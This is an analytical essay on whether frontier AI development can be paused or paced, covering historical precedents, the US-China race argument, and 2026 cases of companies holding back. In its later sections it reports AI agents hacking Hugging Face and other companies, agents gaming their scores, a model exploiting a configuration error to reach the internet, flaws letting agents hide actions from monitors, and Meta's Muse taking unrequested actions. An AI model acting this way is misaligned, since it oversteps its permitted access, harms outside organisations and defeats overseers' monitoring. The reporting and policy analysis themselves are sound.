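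The Asilomar pause held partly because it was short and few laboratories could do the work. Scientists could also name the worrying experiments, most of which depended on public grants. There was hardly any commercial biotechnology yet, as Genentech, the company that began the industry, started in 1976. AI is similar in that few organisations can train a frontier model and the most worrying step, letting AI build its own successors, can be named. But the commercial situation is very different. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the two cases and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which was so anxious to catch up with Airbus that it hid the limitations of the 737 Max. Asilomar therefore shows what pacing might look like, but it gives little reason to expect companies to agree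 to it unprompted.

Human germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on, shows how others can respond when one scientist ignores a shared restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace notes that countries barely pursue this technology, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no formal agreement to avoid it.

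The scientist who broke ranks on germline editing didn't start a race because others had little to gain by following. Any national advantage from edited children would take decades to appear, and most couples who carry an inherited disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos. A company that breaks ranks on AI, by contrast, can win customers within weeks. The possible victims of germline editing were also easy to picture, and the danger to two babies seems to provoke more outrage than the danger AI poses to everyone. If a serious AI accident provoked similar outrage, the two cases would be much more alike.

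The history of biological weapons is the most discouraging precedent for holding back alone. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Most countries later joined a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

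The Soviet Union didn't follow the United States in giving up biological weapons, and the 1972 treaty couldn't force it to. But the United States lost little by giving them up, because it still had nuclear weapons and its generals doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield. Grace wonders whether these weapons just aren't useful. If advanced AI is as useful as its builders expect, a country or company that gave it up while a rival cheated would lose far more, so inspection would be much more important than it was in 1972.

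Restraint has failed most clearly where anyone could copy the technology. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit strong encryption, but programmers could publish the code and anyone could run it. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions. Open-weight models are similarly hard to restrict, because nobody can recall one after its release. Training the next frontier model is different, because it takes a large data centre full of chips that few companies can make.

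### A forecast that helps itself come true

Some critics object to any talk of inevitability. They call it technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe how this affects policy. People first guess that AGI may arrive, then treat the guess as a given, and then fit every other decision around it. Governments end up asking how to align superintelligence with human values instead of whether they want anyone to build it. Müller and Spielkamp think policymakers should treat AGI as one of the outcomes that policy can promote or avoid.

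They also call the assumption that AGI is coming speculative and unsupported by evidence. That part of their case is much weaker now that models can finish tasks that take people many hours and help to build their own successors. But someone convinced that AGI is possible can still accept the rest of their case. Technology, as Karpf puts it, "bends toward money", and the trends that forecasters extrapolate consist largely of decisions to spend money, buy chips and hire researchers.

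A forecast about people's decisions can change those decisions. The usual example is a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their savings. The belief that someone will build AI regardless can work the same way, by leading investors to fund another competitor, researchers to join one, and politicians to reject limits, which increases the number of people building AI. In the forum debate, one participant compared this belief to that of a general who says that war is inevitable and that the only question is how quickly it ends, a view that would keep the general from ever feeling responsible for starting one.

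In his January essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI must end in doom false and self-fulfilling, since people who think they are doomed won't work to prevent it. One reader reasonably asked why the same didn't apply to his claim that nobody could substantially slow AI down. If the people best placed to organise a slowdown say it can't happen, fewer people will try. Altman and Musk quickly supported his later call for pacing, which suggests that American companies' expectations of one another were at least part of the obstacle.

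But a self-fulfilling belief doesn't go away when one person stops holding it. A customer who trusts the bank still loses money if everyone else withdraws theirs. AI developers have spent billions of dollars on the assumption that the race will go on, and governments have adopted the belief too. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Altman told Musk something similar in 2015, and both men now need Trump's help to slow down.

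## Does China's AI programme make American restraint pointless?

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for pacing, President Trump told reporters that he rejected it because he worried about giving up America's edge over China, and that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This is the inevitability argument applied to countries instead of companies. It holds that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does and that the world is safer if the United States gets there first, so American restraint is pointless or even harmful.

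American restraint is pointless if Chinese developers would reach dangerous AI at about the same date anyway. It is worse than pointless if it lets China take the lead and a Chinese lead is dangerous in itself. People who mainly fear losing control of AI should care most about whether restraint delays dangerous AI, while those who mainly fear Chinese power should care most about which country leads.

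Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that the free world's survival was at stake. He also took seriously the danger of losing control of AI, and wanted America to be far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on safety. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first.

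Amodei holds a similar view. In his September essay he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Trump sees little to weigh against beating China, because he dismisses the risk of an AI takeover. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in a call to a technology conference, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think AI could be a catastrophe even if America wins, so their argument depends much more on how long America's lead is.

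### How long is the lead?

Sebastian Raschka's comparison of open-weight and closed models put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), gives the lag on the day each model's weights came out as 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag has since grown to 93 days only because a month has passed without a better open model.

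The true gap may be longer. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the popular index probably misrepresents the frontier, and that he expects open models to stay close only in coding. American companies also have unreleased models. But Chinese companies may finish a model well before they publish its weights, which would make them look further behind than they are.

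America's lead over China is probably between two and ten months. If it is four months, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies keep going at full speed, the Chinese companies will catch up after eight months. The Americans will have done four months' work in that time, so the slowdown will have gained four months. Stopping altogether would also gain four months, but it would use up the lead in four months instead of eight. As long as the follower keeps its speed, the leader can't gain more time than the length of its lead.

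Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so even the longest of these estimates isn't enough. He wrote in September that a coordinated pacing strategy would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. An agreement among American companies could protect them from each other, but not from Chinese companies that hadn't joined. To gain a year or two without losing its lead, the United States needs China to slow down too, or something else to hold China back.

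American restraint might slow China somewhat. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). If the accusation is right, a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies less to copy. If they dropped to three-quarters speed while the Americans dropped to half, the four-month American lead would last sixteen months and the slowdown would gain eight months. That is twice as much as if China kept going at full speed, though still less than a year.

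### What chip controls can do

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier anyway, so the controls haven't yet produced the buffer of a few years that Amodei hoped for in January 2026.

Chips may matter more from now on. They limit both how good a country's best model is and how many copies of a model it can run. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 needs 64 or more AI chips. As AI does more of the work in AI research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. Its lead could then grow even if its rival's best model is almost as good. This is the strongest reason to expect a longer American lead, but it is still only a forecast.

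The controls also have gaps. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. That same week Trump suggested that America could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The length of America's lead is partly a policy choice, and Trump, who won't slow AI down for fear of losing that lead, has also put off tougher limits on chips.

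### What does China want?

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by @IT, China sees open-weight models as the way to get there. A state fund of about $8 billion helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says companies should open the most advanced capabilities to as many people as possible. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that, at a summit in New Delhi in September, President Xi Jinping called for open source and a global pact on governing AI.

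A country could pursue the 2030 goal of leading the world in AI without racing to superintelligence, mostly by getting good, cheap models into its factories and selling them abroad. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Chinese companies can also stay only a few months behind American ones without any government plan to be first. Beijing's apparent lack of interest in such a race is good news for anyone hoping to negotiate, but it doesn't show that China would be slow to build dangerous AI if America stopped.

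### "Cold War playbook"

TechRadar reports that China's government described the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would "serve no one's interests".

A Chinese official could reasonably read Amodei's proposal as an invitation to agree to stay behind. Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger and promised that pacing would preserve America's lead. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it seeks China's cooperation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made much the same accusation on behalf of smaller companies. He said Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an established company supports rules that hold back newer rivals.

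A proposal can benefit the leading country and still be right about the danger. But the Chinese complaint affects whether a deal is possible, because a deal that freezes the current ranking gives the country in second place little reason to sign unless it also fears the technology.

At the White House in September, Xi said that China and America had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, as the Chinese state paper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In public that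 autumn, Trump was more reluctant than Xi to accept limits on AI. But Xi's statements commit him to little, and even signing a treaty does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty while secretly expanding its own programme.

After the September summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments both announced that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and hold talks in November on the technology's risks and benefits. The American statement uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because Trump dislikes the word "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*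 (2026).

Amodei applauded the channel, but it doesn't limit anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but didn't agree on limits to their long-range missiles until 1972. A similar wait would be far too long if Amodei is right that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within a year.

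### Would winning help?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman challenge the case for racing while accepting its two assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear weapons, since a country that can still retaliate hasn't lost. They argue that if all this is true, a country that wants to win has to survive three dangers.

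One danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that they do. It could try to build in secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader could easily lose.

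Loss of control is another risk. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. In theory, people are most likely to lose control during the kind of sudden leap that would give one country a decisive advantage, and a race leaves them less time to prepare.

The last danger is that the winner stops being a democracy. Whoever controlled the system would have unprecedented power over fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, and racing would push the project into secrecy, where the public couldn't influence it. If that is right, the better-hands premise is weaker for countries, because winning could destroy the democracy that made an American victory preferable.

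Defenders of racing can avoid this problem by denying that there will be a sudden leap in AI. But without a sudden leap, a country that comes second can catch up, so a pause of a few months is much less harmful. The argument for racing works only if AI is so powerful that losing is a disaster, and people who believe that should also be very worried about winning. This objection is especially strong against Aschenbrenner's argument.

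*The Manhattan Trap* doesn't show that America should hold back alone, though. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which racing is still the best response to a rival that races. The danger of war they describe is also less certain than it sounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against rogue AI. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a race would increase tension over Taiwan.

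Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already set out the case for racing more fully in *Against racing to AGI*. They identify four assumptions behind it: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other country is racing or probably will. They first grant all four and argue that racing is still a bad idea because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI could take over, a small group could use it to seize power, or countries could fight a preventive war. Rapid disruption could also make institutions collapse one after another, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer control their societies.

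These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. But most of them would also exist if China raced and America didn't, so only the risk that American haste adds counts against American racing.

So a lot depends on assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Rendall cites some reasons for the same doubt: other countries might find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, or steal the technology before the lead brought much advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what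 its opponent does.

This is a good reply to people who assume China's behaviour is fixed. It is weaker against the evidence that Chinese companies follow a few months behind whether or not their government is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* therefore recommends that America make its own AI safer as well as seek cooperation. Some of that work, such as finding out whether a model deceives its developers, is useful whatever China does.

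In October 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get powerful AI first, use it for military superiority and offer the benefits to countries that cooperated. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that people were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be running a "suicide race" that nobody could win. He proposed that countries compete over "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that do valuable work but stay under human control.

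Tegmark's plan requires less trust than a treaty. Each government would stop its own companies from building AI they can't control, for the same reason that it stops them from selling untested drugs. The Chinese Communist Party doesn't want to lose power to a machine any more than the US government does. America and China could later press other countries to do the same. But the plan requires both governments to believe in the danger, and Trump says he doesn't. It is also harder to define a "tool" now than it was in 2024, because companies already sell agents that work unsupervised for hours and use them to build the next models.

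### Pause first, or pace first?

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of how advanced AI might arrive, has the clearest alternative to Amodei's plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out its order of steps:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
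3. If, and only if, the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

Amodei, by contrast, rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would keep developing it at a controlled pace while seeking an agreement with China. Both plans fall back on going as slowly as the lead over China allows. They differ on whether America should stop before it knows what China will do.

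That depends partly on how much time alignment needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two, and thinks the right choices could make the risk "very small". Lifland says his group doesn't believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. If alignment takes many years, the American lead is far too short and a deal with China becomes necessary. Nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take. But the lead is too short even for Amodei's year or two unless chip controls lengthen it, so his plan needs Chinese cooperation more than Part 2 of his essay suggests.

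If America paused completely and Chinese companies kept going, a four-month lead would be gone in four months. The talks that produced the 1972 missile limits took two and a half years, so America would probably have to resume, or accept falling behind, before it had a deal. A short pause of fixed length might still be worth trying, since each month would shorten the lead by a month. If the race is a stag hunt, in which both governments prefer joint restraint but neither wants to hold back alone, a pause could convince a cautious Chinese government that joint restraint was possible. If China would rather race whatever America does, the pause would achieve little beyond the delay, but America would learn something about China's intentions.

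Researchers disagree about whether either side could check that the other was keeping a deal. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has worked for technologies like that. Their view was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because frontier developers use the same data centres, and often the same models, for commercial products and for building more capable AI. Rendall and his co-authors are more doubtful because inspectors can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong.

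Inspectors could still look at hardware. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, and only a few factories make the chips. But Chinese companies also use American chips in third countries, which a count of the chips in China would miss. China also seems unlikely to admit foreign evaluators to its laboratories on the terms that Amodei has offered METR, and America seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic. And if better algorithms start to matter more than bigger training runs, a country could make progress without building anything that an inspector could see.

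Inspection only has to catch serious violations before the cheating country gains a lead the other can't close, so how good it needs to be depends on how fast AI is improving. Occasional inspections would have been enough when a few months of secret work could produce only a slightly better chatbot. If AI can soon design its own successors, the same few months might be decisive, and inspectors would need almost continuous access.

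## What has happened when AI companies held back?

Countries have not yet tried a slowdown verified by inspections. Since 2022, though, individual companies have held something back several times, mostly without inspection. These cases are the best evidence on premise 5, the claim that a developer achieves nothing by holding back on its own. A company that loses ground by holding back can still achieve something. Rivals might slow down too, or copy the practice without slowing down. Even if they ignore it, the world might gain a little time.

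### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. TIME later reported that Dario Amodei feared a release would start a dangerous race. OpenAI started such a race anyway when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google rushed to release a competitor, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about a year after training it.

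Anthropic probably lost a lot by holding back its chatbot, since ChatGPT became the best-known one, though nobody can say how well a chatbot from an unknown start-up would have done. In return, the company may have delayed the start of the public race by a few months. It couldn't have delayed the race much longer alone, because other companies could launch whenever they were willing to.

Anthropic didn't publicize its decision to hold back, so OpenAI and Google could hardly have followed its example, and the public learned of it only after the race had begun. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company holds back openly.

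### A promise to stop

Anthropic made its restraint public in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied dangerous abilities in a model to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

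Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such documents. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Still, this is a fairly good example of rivals following a company that moved first.

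Following was easy at that stage, since a promise to stop doesn't constrain a company until a model triggers it. The closest call described in public came in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing out models of their own. Amodei ordered more tests, which took nearly a week and showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. He called the decision painful, which helps explain why the company came to worry about a promise that might stop it for months.

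Anthropic also changed the terms of its safeguards as they came closer to applying. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protection. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and hadn't done so in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. About a week before the release, it also decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, because it didn't consider them an important part of the threat. Each change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic wrote the commitments, judged whether a model had triggered them, and could revise them before making that judgment.

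In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if other developers did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide list unilaterally. The company justifies this with premise 5, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development and the careful one could no longer do its own safety research.

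Anthropic gave three other reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, which left the company in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone. Washington had also turned against regulation, and no company could build some of the stricter safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND has said that meeting its highest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, also cited "heightened competition".

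Anthropic conceded in the new policy that no careful developer had yet had to pause while others raced ahead. It gave up its promise to pause because of how it expected its rivals to act, so nobody found out whether OpenAI or Google would have slowed down if Anthropic had paused.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with several conditional ones. One is to hold back while it is well ahead. Another is to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and to delay its own development until it matches them. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

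This is how a player in a stag hunt behaves when it is willing to cooperate but unsure of the others. The weakness is that Anthropic has to delay to match its competitors only if all of those with highly capable models can make a convincing case for their safety. If just one can't, Anthropic no longer has to match the rest.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the candour in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." But he complained that the company would now rely on arguments that Anthropic itself found reasonable. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, whereas previously it had to pause under certain conditions.

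### A model for selected customers

That same month, Anthropic held back a model without pausing its development. The company didn't put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them.

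General customers waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as the first public model in the Mythos class, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, two months is a large part of a lead. But a limited release mainly reduces sales and does little to slow research, because the company's staff can keep using the model.

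Rivals still built models with similar abilities. By August, OpenAI thought its next model might be dangerous enough at hacking to cross the highest threshold in its safety framework. Restricting Mythos couldn't have prevented that, but it gave people who defend software about two months to prepare before the public could use a similar model. They benefited even though no rival slowed down, a possibility that premise 5 leaves out. A company that builds something dangerous first can use its lead to help others prepare for it.

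### OpenAI stops part of its training

OpenAI held back after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face noticed the intruder first, about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that the intruder was its own AI. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* cites an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than its staff could easily follow. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, along with a technical report and a separate investigation by METR. The causes OpenAI examines include agents' attempts to game their scores and "difficult tasks without a safe exit".

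Other companies besides OpenAI had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company, and in September Google admitted, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

Of the four, OpenAI announced the clearest halt. On 18 August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company did smaller ones to check its safeguards. OpenAI also paused many experiments involving Astra,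 its next model, until it could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI attributed its decision about Astra to its Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. So a framework of the kind Anthropic had hoped other companies would adopt did eventually make a leading company stop some of its work, six months after Anthropic had dropped its own promise to do so. OpenAI might have written such a framework without Anthropic's example, and after such an embarrassing break-in it might have paused without any framework. But if Anthropic's example influenced the framework at all, Anthropic's 2023 promise had more effect on OpenAI than premise 5 allows.

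The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". He evidently thought acting alone was worthwhile, at least when the danger was to other people's computers and to OpenAI's reputation, whereas premise 5 implies that acting alone is pointless.

OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring, which is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, uses about 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitors. It was also a bad time to slow down, because OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. These figures come from 刘 (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news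 report. In the same report, Altman explains that a new model was still on its way and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out about two weeks after the announcement, so any launch lost to the pause would be a later one.

Online sceptics quoted in the same report asked how outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problems. One suggested that "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. That suspicion is hard to dispel because a pause for either reason looks the same from outside. OpenAI would not tell Reuters when its two-week pause had started.

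OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

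Outsiders could see more this time, though not enough. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its live safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training.

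### Meta goes at its own pace

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 15 September that his company had delayed the launch of Muse for several months to run more safety tests and security reviews. The delay was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but Zuckerberg did not mention any halt in training.

Zuckerberg used Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch to argue against an organised slowdown. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace it needs to train its models safely, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that companies would face legal and financial consequences if their models did harm, and that customers would drop AI that didn't act as they intended.

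This reply to the inevitability argument is odd for a critic of racing to hear, because it says that companies don't have to race and so don't need help to stop. It may be true of everyday faults that customers notice and can sue over. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to sue, or one that harms people who never bought the product.

Muse is weak evidence that delaying a release prevents even everyday faults. After the launch, the agent took actions that nobody had asked for, and Meta employees worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). The extra months may have prevented worse problems, but outsiders can't tell whether the delay helped without knowing what Meta tested.

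### Autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in early September, held back as an individual. He gave up all his shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His announcement drew more than 125 million views.

Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also rejected the argument that the race excused his employer. He wrote that trying to speed through alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, and he told researchers not to dismiss the matter as happening anyway (Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). He thought the Hugging Face attack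 had made a deal among American companies more realistic. Preventing a global race might require bigger sacrifices, he wrote, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (English text in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

Amodei published his call for pacing within days of Coxon's resignation, but others had already been moving the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written the weekend before that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". More than 1,000 technology workers had already signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Coxon's resignation probably helped make the subject impossible to avoid. It also drew an unusually frank reply from Evan Hubinger, who wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan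 yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Anthropic then offered to let in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI matched the offer the same day. This is the quickest case of a rival following another company's lead, but the offer was also one of the easiest to copy, and by Mowshowitz's account neither company has fully kept its promise.

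Anthropic spent the autumn calling for frontier AI development to slow down. But METR, which the company had invited to look at its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

Google didn't slow down either. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place in the firm's rankings in late October, though only selected users could try it. By mid-November the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were both ahead of Neon. OpenAI was still near the top after pausing twice since the summer. Two short pauses plainly didn't stop the company from competing, but this doesn't prove that restraint does little harm to a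 developer's position, because a pause in training affects models that come out months later.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had forced the decision, and that the delay would last longer if safety work hadn't made enough progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

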